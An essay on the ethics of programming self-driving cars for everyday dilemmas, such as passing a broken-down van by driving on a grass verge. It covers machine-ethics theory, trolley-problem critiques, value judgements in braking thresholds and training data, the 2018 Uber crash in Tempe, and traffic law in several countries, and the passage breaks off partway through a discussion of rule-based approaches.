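# Ethical Decision Rules for Self-Driving Cars in Everyday Driving

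## The problem: may a self-driving car drive on grass?

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. Traffic law and physics determine much of what the software must do, such as stopping at red lights and keeping enough distance to brake. But drivers often meet small situations that the law leaves unclear, and they handle them with habit and common sense. The developers of a self-driving car have to decide in advance what it will do in such situations, by writing a rule or by training the software on examples. Doing this well takes engineering, law and machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways.

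In this invented case, a van has broken down and blocks the lane in front of a self-driving car. The centre line is solid, and a bend limits the view of the oncoming lane to 60 m. A verge, here a flat strip of public grass, runs beside the carriageway (the part of the road built for vehicles), with no kerb in between. The car could pass the van in nine seconds by driving 25 m on the grass at 10 km/h.

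The car can wait behind the van, which endangers hardly anyone but holds up everybody in the queue. It can cross the solid line, but an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 60 m in just over four seconds, so one that was out of sight when the manoeuvre began could arrive before it ended. An alert driver on a dry road could probably stop, but the self-driving car would be relying on that. It can also drive on the grass verge, where the likely damage is a pair of tyre tracks. Whether the law allows the car to cross the line or use the verge depends on the country and the wording of its rules. Many people would probably drive on the grass without hesitation, but would have trouble explaining why it was acceptable.

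Small changes in the situation can change the answer. If the grass is a private lawn, driving on it damages someone's property without their consent. If children are playing there, it endangers people who had no reason to expect a car. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, waiting could harm a patient about whom the software has no information. And if nobody knows how long the van will stay, there is no definite delay to weigh against the damage to the grass. A two-minute wait and a two-hour wait call for different behaviour, but they look the same at the start.

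### Where a rule about grass can sit

Driving software traditionally has three parts. Perception determines the current state of the world, prediction forecasts its future states, and planning chooses turns, acceleration and steering, according to a talk at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair that discussed Waymo's robotaxi system. Each part uses the output of the one before it.

In the grass case, perception turns sensor measurements into a description of the scene that includes a stationary van, a solid line, an empty stretch of oncoming lane and a green surface to the side. Prediction then estimates what will move. Whether the van is an obstacle to get past depends on this forecast, because a van stopped in traffic will soon move and a broken-down one will not. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo uses both fast- and slow-thinking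 AI to predict what other road users will do. The planner then chooses the car's next movements by comparing trajectories, which are possible paths over the next seconds with their speeds. A common design discards trajectories that break a fixed limit, uses a formula called a cost function to give each remaining trajectory a number, and selects the trajectory with the lowest number.

A rule about grass can enter this process at five places, and the choice of place matters. The first is the map. If the map of drivable area ends at the edge of the carriageway, the planner never evaluates a path across the verge, and quite possibly nobody at the company ever asked whether it should. The second is the set of labels that the perception system attaches to what the sensors detect. Somebody has to decide whether grass counts as a surface or an obstacle, and whether a mown verge and a flower bed get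 the same label.

The rule can also be a constraint on the planner. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguished hard constraints, which a machine must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. "Never leave the carriageway" as a hard constraint keeps the car behind the van until the van moves. As a soft constraint, it needs a violation score to measure how far the car has stretched it. A related method adds a penalty for grass to the cost function. Suppose somebody sets the penalty for a metre of grass equal to that for ten seconds of waiting. Then 25 m of grass carries the same penalty as 250 seconds of waiting, and a car that keeps count of its waiting time will wait a little over four minutes before it moves onto the verge. Finally, the rule can come from the training data. A system that learns from recorded driving will pick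 up what the recorded drivers did at verges, unless an engineer has filtered those clips out as mistakes.

The five places also interfere with one another. A low penalty for driving on grass has no effect if the map has already excluded the verge, and a carefully written constraint about lawns is useless if the perception system gives lawns and verges the same label.

Some companies have moved away from the three-part division towards a single "end-to-end" system that turns sensor data into driving commands. Such a system may contain no separate map layer or cost term that an engineer could edit, so a rule about grass has to come in mainly through training. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned that relying on such systems adds risk, because even the best models still hallucinate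 and a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo competes with the companies he was criticising, but separate parts do let an engineer check each one for the reason the car never uses the verge.

Waymo's own system relies heavily on learning too. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator in which the Driver trains, and a Critic that evaluates its performance, all built on one underlying model. In such a system, the Critic's evaluations also act as a rule about driving on grass. If the Critic marks every wheel on the grass as a fault, training will presumably teach the Driver to avoid grass, regardless of the written policy.

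### Four kinds of ethical machine

Whether a car that assigns a penalty to driving on grass makes a moral decision depends on how demanding the definition of a moral decision is. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor describes four levels of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and every car is also an ethical impact agent. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in many situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too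 and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

A car whose map stops at the kerb line is an implicit agent, because its design keeps it off the grass, just as a cash machine's design protects an account. In the ambulance variant, the car will stay off the grass while the ambulance waits, unless a designer foresaw ambulances. An explicit agent would have to recognise that there is only a modest reason to keep off public grass and a stronger one to let an ambulance through. A car with a cost function falls between the two. It weighs considerations against each other, but only those that someone has listed and assigned fixed weights.

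Moor wanted research to aim at explicit agents, because he thought implicit ones were not enough and full ones were out of reach for now. He thought the most serious objection to the project was that computers lacked common-sense knowledge, on which ethics depends heavily. Software has acquired a good deal of this knowledge since he wrote in 2009, but designers still have reason to worry about gaps in it when a car might drive on the verge, because the relevant knowledge is so varied. Soft ground can trap a car, a lawn has an owner, and a ball on the grass suggests a child nearby.

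*The Challenge of Moral Machines* (Wallach, 2009) describes two ways to give a system this knowledge. In a top-down approach, rules, standards or theories guide the system's design. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns unstated rules from experience and is rewarded for good conduct. Wallach developed these ideas with Colin Allen, and both thought that each approach had problems when used alone.

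The top-down approach runs into trouble when one tries to write the rule. "Do not drive on grass" is clear but gives the wrong answer when an ambulance is waiting. "Do not drive on grass unless necessary" gives better answers, but only to a reader who already has the sense of what counts as necessary that the rule was supposed to supply. Allen and colleagues make the more general point that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but moral behaviour has no clear task specification. They expected a constraint-based machine to behave inoffensively only in the kinds of situations its designers had predicted.

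Bottom-up learning avoids the drafting problem, but it can teach a car bad habits. People drive across verges for both good and bad reasons, and a recording seldom shows which. Allen and colleagues noted that raising children to be moral is unreliable, which is a reason for caution about training machines in a similar way. Wallach concluded that designers would have to combine the two approaches and add other abilities, such as reading people's intentions. His description of the learning algorithms of his day as far behind very young children is out of date, but bad examples remain a problem because a better learner copies bad habits more faithfully.

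### Trolleys and verges

For a long time, most discussion of the ethics of self-driving cars was about the trolley problem, with little about driving on verges. The problem goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think it is permissible to steer the trolley but wrong to push a large man off a bridge to stop it, though either act would kill one person to save five. The philosophical problem is to explain the difference. Similarly, a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash might have to choose between hitting five pedestrians and killing its passenger. Hölzer (2025) recounts in *Enter Technico* that the Moral Machine experiment put such choices to the public online and collected 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories.

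Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with car engineers at Stanford, thinks this attention went to the wrong cases. He raised four objections, and *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) tries to answer them. The first is that the conditions for a trolley case rarely occur together. The crash must be unavoidable, yet the car must have enough control left to choose whom it hits. At low speed the car has time to choose, but it can often stop, or the harms are unequal because a passenger would survive an impact that kills a pedestrian. At high speed the harms may be equally grave, but the car has little control left.

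Himmelreich's second objection is that trolley cases suggest a top-down design, in which a machine consults a principle and then acts, while engineers increasingly train neural networks that contain no such explicit step. The third is that trolley cases are about what one person should do, whereas a society whose members disagree deeply about this needs a way to settle on rules that people with different values can live with. Himmelreich regards that as a political problem.

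The last objection is that everyone in a trolley case knows what each action will bring about, whereas a car has only probabilities, and it is doubtful how far intuitions about such artificial choices can be trusted. Some support for this doubt comes from a smaller study, described by Hölzer, in which participants could also choose to treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. A 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, which argues that public opinion on dilemmas should inform regulation, cites the same study as showing that 81.6% still wanted to save the larger group. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment. If he is right, even the preference for saving more lives, which looked like the firmest result in the field,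 depends on which options the survey offers.

Himmelreich proposes studying mundane situations instead, and he gives two reasons why they are harder than they look. One is that software needs specific instructions. Writing for The Conversation after a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, he recalled his surprise that the Stanford engineers spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. A human driver who is unsure about a pedestrian slows down. Engineers have to specify how much the car should slow, at what distance, and at what estimated chance that the pedestrian will step out. He argues that copying people does not solve this, because they drive badly and unfairly. Researchers in Portland found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians at crossings as white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. A rule for driving on the verge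 has to be just as specific. "Go round if it's safe and you're not wrecking anything" is adequate advice for a new driver, but engineers cannot implement it as it stands.

The other reason is scale. One driver's habits make little difference to traffic, but one company's software drives every car in its fleet, so "algorithms become policy". A single driver who drives on the verge leaves two tracks that may have grown over by spring. If the van stands there all afternoon and fifty cars with the same software each cross the 25 m of grass to pass it, the verge turns to mud, even though each decision was reasonable on its own. A fleet that always waits could also block a road for hours where human drivers would have passed a few at a time.

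Despite these objections, the usefulness of the trolley comparison remains controversial, as Nyholm (2023) notes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Keeling concedes that algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return a permitted action assume knowledge that no car has, and that they do not fit how engineers build cars. But he denies that dilemmas must happen to be useful. No real gas satisfies the assumptions behind the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, but the law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Similarly, he argues, an idealised case can show which properties of an action matter morally. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a car could either ram the motorcyclist to save the crowd or brake and let the motorcyclist keep skidding. Keeling thinks that braking is permissible,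 and if so, minimising harm cannot be the only thing that matters.

His answer on uncertainty is more technical. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, an agent considers several possible states of the world, ω₁ to ωₙ, and gives each a degree of belief cr(ωᵢ). An action a leads to outcome xᵢ in state ωᵢ, and that outcome has a value u(xᵢ). The agent should pick the action with the highest expected value:

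EU(a) = cr(ω₁)·u(x₁) + … + cr(ωₙ)·u(xₙ)

In the solid-line case, one possible state is that a car is behind the bend, and another is that the road is empty. Keeling argues that trolley cases bear only on u, which concerns what is good or bad about an outcome. That question is the same whether or not the outcome is certain, and it must be answered before anyone can calculate an expected value. This seems right, but it leaves open whether dilemmas about death are a good guide to the part of u that matters in the grass case, which is mostly about delay, turf and small risks.

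Patrick Lin, one of the first philosophers to write about ethics for self-driving cars, defends far-fetched cases by comparing them to laboratory experiments. Scientists have sent spiders into space to learn how weightlessness affects their webs, and the experiment is useful even though spiders don't live there. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter for the US National Academies, agree that thought experiments are useful. They count Lin among the "optimists", who would apply the verdict on a trolley case to a car in a similar-looking crash, and they think both the optimists and their opponents misunderstand what the cases are for. Basl and Behrends see trolley cases as tests of general principles. Designers can then apply the principles that survive to their actual decision, which is how to train a system for everything it will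 meet.

In their illustration, two programmers argue about how much of the training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. Both want to save as many lives as possible. One points out that training the car heavily on rare crashes could make it worse at ordinary driving, and so cause more crashes. If that is true, following the principle "save the most lives" may mean leaving unavoidable crashes out of the training data altogether, even though the resulting car will occasionally hit five people where it could have hit one.

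A principle drawn from extreme cases can sometimes apply directly to driving on the verge. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, assumes that one should divert the trolley and still concludes that a car should not swerve around a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He is writing about emergencies, but the same reasoning applies to the variant with children on the grass, where the manoeuvre would move a burden from the people in the queue onto people who had no part in the problem. It doesn't help with the empty public verge, where the open question is how many minutes of waiting justify 25 m of tyre tracks. The trolley literature provides no way to weigh the delay against the damage.

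The trolley method may be more useful in everyday driving than the trolley verdicts. The method is to change one fact of a case at a time and keep the rest fixed, and it works for lawns as well as railways. Suppose someone would let the car onto the public verge after a five-minute wait but never onto the private lawn. That person cares about ownership as well as damage to grass, and a cost function that applies the same penalty to every metre of grass omits ownership.

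Basl and Behrends' argument about crashes also applies to grass. A team that wants its car to get past broken-down vans could add a few thousand clips of drivers using verges to the training data. The network may learn what the team intended, but it may also learn to treat all grass as somewhat more drivable, including grass where children play. An engineer who decides how many clips to add is therefore deciding how much risk to accept on lawns in exchange for shorter waits behind vans, even if the engineer sees it as a question about data.

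## Finding the value judgements in a learning system

Some philosophers think that everyone who builds a learning system makes partly ethical choices, as the engineer with the verge clips does. But Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 40% of people believed that computer programs could make decisions without human bias.

The argument for the general claim runs as follows:

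1. A learning system needs a target, data to learn from, and a measure of error.
2. People choose all three, and they could reasonably have chosen differently.
3. Different choices benefit and harm different people, or the same people to different degrees.
4. A choice about who gets benefits and who bears harms is partly an ethical choice.
5. So building a learning system always involves ethical choices.

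To support the claim that people could have chosen differently, Johnson uses an old point about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to new ones. Any finite set of observations fits more than one generalisation. Suppose a training set contains fifty recordings of drivers who came to a blocked lane beside some grass and waited. The recordings fit the rules "never drive on grass", "stay off wet grass" and "wait five minutes before using the grass". To arrive at one of these rules, the system needs an assumption that the recordings don't contain, such as a preference for simple patterns. Different assumptions suit different problems, so, in Johnson's words, "there can be no algorithm for building algorithms".

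The measure of error also leaves room for choice. Johnson's main example is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that, outside special cases, no program can give two groups equally accurate scores, equal rates of false alarms, and equal rates of missed reoffenders all at once. Each of these is a reasonable measure of fairness, so somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

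It may not be obvious whether a choice like this is ethical or merely technical. By one test from the ethics of algorithms, a program contains a value judgement if two designers who agree on the facts but hold different values would have good reason to build it differently. A program that puts names in alphabetical order contains none, because only one output is correct. But if a planner has a penalty for driving on grass, a designer who cares mostly about the council's turf would set it differently from one who cares mostly about the people in the queue, even given the same data, so the planner contains a value judgement.

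### Inductive risk

Philosophers argued about a similar problem in science in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would accept a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence.

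The chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is now called inductive risk. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas traces the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel. Johnson applies the idea to a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. An accuracy of 70% is inconvenient but acceptable if the program switches on office lights, but its makers should demand near perfection if it prevents a self-driving car from hitting people.

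Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. He considered the hypothesis that a batch of vaccine is free of active polio virus. The same probability might justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p is still accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Johnson notes that some philosophers reject this answer because they don't regard assigning a probability as accepting a hypothesis.

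A company can build Jeffrey's division of labour into a car. The perception software outputs a 3% probability that the shape on the verge is a child, and the planner selects an action based on that probability. A scientist can stop at the probability, but the car has to brake or keep going, so this design only moves the value judgement from the perception team to the planning team.

### When should the car brake?

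Suppose the software gives a probability p that a shape ahead is a pedestrian in the car's path. If the car brakes and nobody is there, the needless stop has a cost, C_false, which includes a jolt for the passengers, some delay, and a chance that the car behind runs into it. If the car drives on and somebody is there, the cost is C_miss. Assume for simplicity that braking always prevents the collision and that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

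braking: (1 − p) · C_false

driving on: p · C_miss

Braking is better when p · C_miss is greater than (1 − p) · C_false. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%. Only the ratio matters here, and Jeffrey made the more general point that a choice between two actions requires only the ratios of certain differences in value. So the engineers have to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian, but they don't have to put a price on a life. Where a miss would probably kill someone, many people would want a ratio much higher than 1,000. At a ratio of a million, though, the car would brake for shadows and plastic bags, and it might be unable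 to finish even a short trip.

Choosing the threshold that gives the highest accuracy, meaning the largest share of correct decisions, is still a value judgement. Accuracy counts every error equally, so maximising it amounts to assuming that a missed pedestrian is exactly as bad as a needless stop. That assumption puts the threshold at 50%.

In an invented example, a car meets 10,000 uncertain shapes, of which 100 are pedestrians. With a high threshold, it misses 40 pedestrians and makes 10 needless stops, so its accuracy is 99.5%. With a low threshold, it misses 2 pedestrians and makes 400 needless stops, and its accuracy falls to 96%. Even a detector that never reported a pedestrian would be 99% accurate. The low threshold avoids 38 misses but adds 390 needless stops, so it is better if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a needless stop. Nearly everyone would agree that it is,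 but that judgement does not come from the test results.

The right ratio also changes with the situation. A car driving along the verge at 10 km/h loses only a few seconds by stopping for a vague shape in the grass. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, a needless emergency stop could kill someone, so the car should require more evidence before it brakes hard.

The formula allows only two options, braking fully or doing nothing. Jeffrey compared betting, where people can adjust their stake, with walking out onto a frozen lake, where "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way". Drivers are usually closer to the bettor, because they can slow down without stopping. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and failing to brake for a pedestrian does 1,000. Slowing gently does 0.1 units of harm if nobody is there and prevents 80% of the harm if somebody is. The car should then start to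 slow when the probability of a pedestrian reaches about 0.01%, and brake fully only above about 0.45%. Adding the milder option makes the car respond at a much lower probability, but raises the threshold for an emergency stop.

Slowing down also gives the sensors more time. Douglas points out that changing a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and that reducing both takes a better test. In the animal studies Douglas discusses, better tests are expensive. A two-year cancer study on just 200 rats cost about $3 million. A second look at a shape on the grass takes a few seconds, and the people in the queue lose that time too.

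### Labels, data and rewards

A threshold works only as well as the probability that the software compares with it, and that probability depends on earlier choices, including the list of classes in the training data. Some driving datasets have a class called "driveable surface" and put grass in a separate class called "terrain". A system that learns these classes well will classify a grass verge as not driveable with high confidence. This is correct according to the labels, but the labels combine a physical fact about what a car can roll over with a judgement about where cars belong. The judgement is easy to overlook because it is sensible most of the time. Separate classes for verges, lawns and flower beds would cost more, and an annotator often can't tell from a photograph who owns the grass.

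Annotators also have to judge borderline cases. Douglas describes a 1978 study of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers at least three times between 1978 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. On the last occasion, seven experts disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide healthy will raise few false alarms but will make dioxins look safer than they are, which could lead to weaker regulation. Calling them all cancerous may lead to unnecessary rules for industry. Similarly, an annotator who labels every blurred shape on a verge as a bush is helping to decide how the car will treat children, probably without realising it. The annotator may just be following a one-line instruction that was written quickly.

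The choice of training data can hide harm to a particular group. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average differences in their metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and many of these women were still unfit to drive the next morning. Similarly, a pedestrian detector trained and tested mostly on adults could do very well on average and still miss small children, who are the most likely to be playing on the grass.

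Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, is more concerned with the rewards that guide a car's learning. Roff expected self-driving cars to use a model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the world is in one of several states, but the car can't observe directly which one. It has a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state, and it updates the belief as observations come in. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The designers attach a reward to each combination of state and action, and the value of a policy is the total reward that the car can expect from following it:

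V(b) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In the grass case, the unobserved state is whether the van has broken down. The longer the van stands there with its hazard lights flashing, the more likely it is to have broken down. Waiting therefore delays the car but also gives it information, which the braking formula does not account for.

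Even the discount factor, γ, involves a value judgement. Suppose the car loses one point for each second of waiting and 250 points for driving 25 m on the grass, the same exchange rate as in the earlier example. If γ is 0.99 per second, the total penalty for waiting forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points, so the car will never drive on the grass, although nobody decided that it should wait forever. If γ is 0.999, the total is 1,000 points, and the car will drive on the grass once it expects the van to stay for about five more minutes. An engineer might easily change γ from one value to the other to make training run more smoothly.

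Roff adds that designers have to make trade-offs between goals, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable, and that their choice of mathematical method can favour some behaviour over others. They usually can't solve a realistic POMDP exactly, so they use approximations and give up any guarantee that the car will find the best policy. Roff thinks that it would be absurd to treat the car as having moral obligations, and that we should question the engineers who chose its objectives.

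An end-to-end system that learns to copy recorded driving may have no hand-written reward, but it still needs a loss function, the formula that measures error during training. If the loss is the distance between the system's path and the human driver's path, a metre too far towards oncoming traffic counts the same as a metre too far onto the grass.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of what the software did in the last seconds before the impact.

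The car was travelling at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, the software changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change, it discarded the record of her past positions, which it needed to predict her path. It assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for that.

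The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to verify the hazard and give the operator time to take control, but it did not alert the operator that it was doing so. The car travelled nearly 19 m during that second. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because its designers had reserved maximum braking for collisions that it could prevent entirely. It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

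When Uber chose the one-second delay, it was weighing C_false against C_miss, whether or not anyone there described it that way. It accepted a greater risk of responding late to a real hazard to reduce needless emergency stops. That might have been defensible if an attentive operator had been there to deal with the hazards that the software handled badly. But the operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB concluded that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that usually works. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking systems without fully replacing them.

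A lower braking threshold would probably not have saved the woman. For most of the 5.6 seconds, the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's way, so it detected no emergency. The more basic mistakes were in the classes and in the designers' assumptions about how members of each class would behave. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. It also let the car brake up to its limit even when braking could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. The old design had in effect given no weight to whether a person was hit at 39 mph or at a lower speed.

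### Could the law and the owner decide?

Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, think there is much less need for machine ethics than its supporters suppose. Society, they say, has already settled many ethical questions about driving through laws that a car only has to obey. The car does not need to consider whether stopping at a stop sign is right. Where the law leaves a matter to individuals, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker, the car should follow the preferences of its owner or user.

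People rarely bother to change more than a few settings, so Etzioni and Etzioni propose an "ethics bot" that would work out the owner's values from their behaviour. If someone buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and gives money to an environmental group, the bot might instruct their car to turn off its engine at stops. A simple version already exists in the Nest thermostat, which observes a household for a week and then adjusts the heating to suit it. Etzioni and Etzioni are not worried about owners with harmful preferences, because the law already covers anything society considers significantly harmful. In the very rare cases that neither the law nor the bot covers, they would let the car choose at random whom to harm, and have no-fault insurance compensate the victims.

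Etzioni and Etzioni are right that a car can respect a speed limit without having opinions about it. The general argument concerns the choices of the people who build the car, so it doesn't require the car to be a moral agent either. But their two sources of guidance leave out most of the choices described so far. An engineer can't work out from a legal duty to take care around pedestrians whether the car should brake at 1% or at 0.1%. And the owner seems the wrong person to ask, because the main risk falls on pedestrians, who never agreed to the owner's preferences. Etzioni and Etzioni acknowledge that some decisions combine law and personal choice. For example, the law often requires drivers to yield to pedestrians, but considerate drivers leave them more room than the law requires. Etzioni and Etzioni would let the ethics bot decide how much room to leave, so a pedestrian's safety margin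 would depend on the preferences of the car's owner.

The same problem arises with driving on the grass verge, where the council pays for the damage and everyone in the queue benefits. The owner's feelings about driving on grass are only a small part of what matters. In a robotaxi, it is hard to see whose preferences the system should use, since the passenger may be in the car for only ten minutes and the company that runs it has a whole fleet to consider.

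Their own evidence about settings is also awkward for them, because if most people keep the default, whoever chooses it decides for most people. The ethics bot doesn't remove the problem, because it is another learning system with a target, data and a measure of error. Somebody has to decide whether buying recycled paper is evidence of how a person feels about tyre tracks. Even choosing victims at random is a moral position, and anyone who thinks a car should save the larger group will reject it.

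### Does it always hold?

Johnson's claim covers only programs that replace or supplement human decisions, use real-world data and affect other people. The argument fails if it is extended to every learning system. Suppose a hobbyist trains a small network on a home computer to tell circles from squares, and deletes it the same evening. The hobbyist could have chosen a different target, different data and a different measure of error. But the network's mistakes affected nobody, so none of these choices spread benefits and harms differently from any other.

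Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, argues that technical preferences can contain values, which could support "always" even in the hobbyist's case. Scientists often regard simplicity and agreement with accepted theories as neutral virtues, but Longino holds that preferring them can help preserve an unjust status quo. In the Ambien trials, for example, treating everyone as one kind of body was simpler, and it harmed women. It is much harder to see whom a preference for simplicity could harm when the subject is circles and squares. Hempel's view, as Douglas reports it, seems more plausible here. When no particular action depends on a hypothesis, scientists still have to weigh the possible errors, but they can do so by the aims of science itself, such as reliable and systematic knowledge.

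Another defence is that somebody might later use the network to cause harm. That is true of almost anything people make or teach, including school geometry, so the risk is not specific to machine learning.

The argument does hold wherever a system's errors or successes affect somebody, and in a self-driving car this includes some parts that look harmless. One example is a program that picks out interesting recordings of drives for engineers to review. It never controls a car, and nobody is hurt if it discards a dull recording by mistake. But if it discards recordings in which a car on a verge came close to a child, the engineers won't see them and may never add them to the training data. Setting the program's threshold too high could make the cars more dangerous, and the engineer who sets it may be thinking only about how many recordings the team has time to watch.

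## Reading the law: what it forbids, permits and leaves open

Etzioni and Etzioni thought that traffic law had already settled many of the ethical questions about driving. The blocked lane is a good test of this, because most countries have rules about where vehicles may drive. To program a car to follow such a rule, a developer has to work out which surfaces the rule covers, what exceptions it has, and what the car would need to know to apply them.

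### What the law provides

Section 34 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, in *Part I Principal Road Safety Provisions*, makes it an offence to drive "without lawful authority" on land that is not part of a road, or on a footpath or bridleway. A car therefore may not drive onto a private lawn unless the owner agrees. The rule for a verge is less clear, because a verge may or may not be part of a road. The official annex *The road user and the law* defines "road" broadly, generally including footpaths and cycle tracks, and a public verge usually belongs to the highway beside it. The ban on driving off the road doesn't cover a verge that belongs to the highway, but it does cover grass that belongs to a neighbouring park, and the two look the same to a camera.

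Section 34 also lets people drive onto land within fifteen yards of a road, but only to park there. So if the grass is not part of the road, the car could drive onto it to park without breaking section 34, but would commit an offence by driving onto it to get past the van. Another exception protects a driver who proves that the purpose was "saving life or extinguishing fire or meeting any other like emergency". Getting past a broken-down van would hardly qualify. Making way for an ambulance might, if a life is at stake, but the car would have no information about why the ambulance was called. There is very little case law on this exception, mainly because prosecutors bring only the cases they think appropriate, according to *Automated Vehicles* (2018), a consultation paper by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the two bodies that advise on law reform in Britain.

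In *The Highway Code*, the official guide for British road users, Rule 145 (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*) forbids driving on a pavement, footpath or bridleway except to reach property lawfully or in an emergency. According to the Code's introduction, the capitalised "MUST NOT" in the rule marks a legal requirement. The rule doesn't mention verges, so it doesn't forbid driving on the grass unless a footpath crosses it. Its exception is also looser than the law behind it. "An emergency" could cover more than saving life and putting out fires, and the Highway Act 1835, which the rule also cites, has no explicit exceptions. A car programmed from the Code's wording may therefore mount pavements more readily than one programmed from the statutes.

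In Britain, where the nearer of two white centre lines is solid, rule 129 still lets a driver cross it if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. A car that stayed behind the van because of the line alone would therefore be stricter than the law. But the bend prevents the car from determining whether the road will stay clear for long enough, so passing the van, which the law plainly provides for, relies more than any other option on another driver braking.

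American states base much of their traffic law on the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that each state can adopt and amend. It allows overtaking on the right, which is the verge side in America, only where this is safe and never by driving off the roadway. The roadway excludes the shoulder and the grass beyond it, so this is the clearest prohibition among the four provisions. The code leaves open whether passing a stationary van counts as overtaking. When an obstruction makes it necessary, the code instead allows a driver to move left of the centre while giving way to oncoming traffic.

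French article R412-7 requires vehicles to stay on the carriageway except in cases of *nécessité absolue*. *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance* (Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012) translates this as "absolute emergency", though the French is closer to "absolute necessity". The van is not an emergency, but getting past it might well become a necessity if it stays for two days. Under the article, a short delay does not justify driving on the verge, but the article does not specify how long a delay would.

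### From words to code

Morignot and Nashashibi wrote rules for almost the same situation, in which a lorry unloading furniture blocks a lane with a solid line on one side and a pavement on the other. They thought nobody would blame a driver for crossing the line safely after a reasonable wait, and wanted an automated vehicle to be able to do the same. Their program represents the scene as a list of facts, such as which lane a car is in and what lies beside that lane. One rule moves the car into the opposite lane if it has stopped behind another vehicle, the opposite lane is clear, and the car's "driver emotion" has changed from relaxed to nervous.

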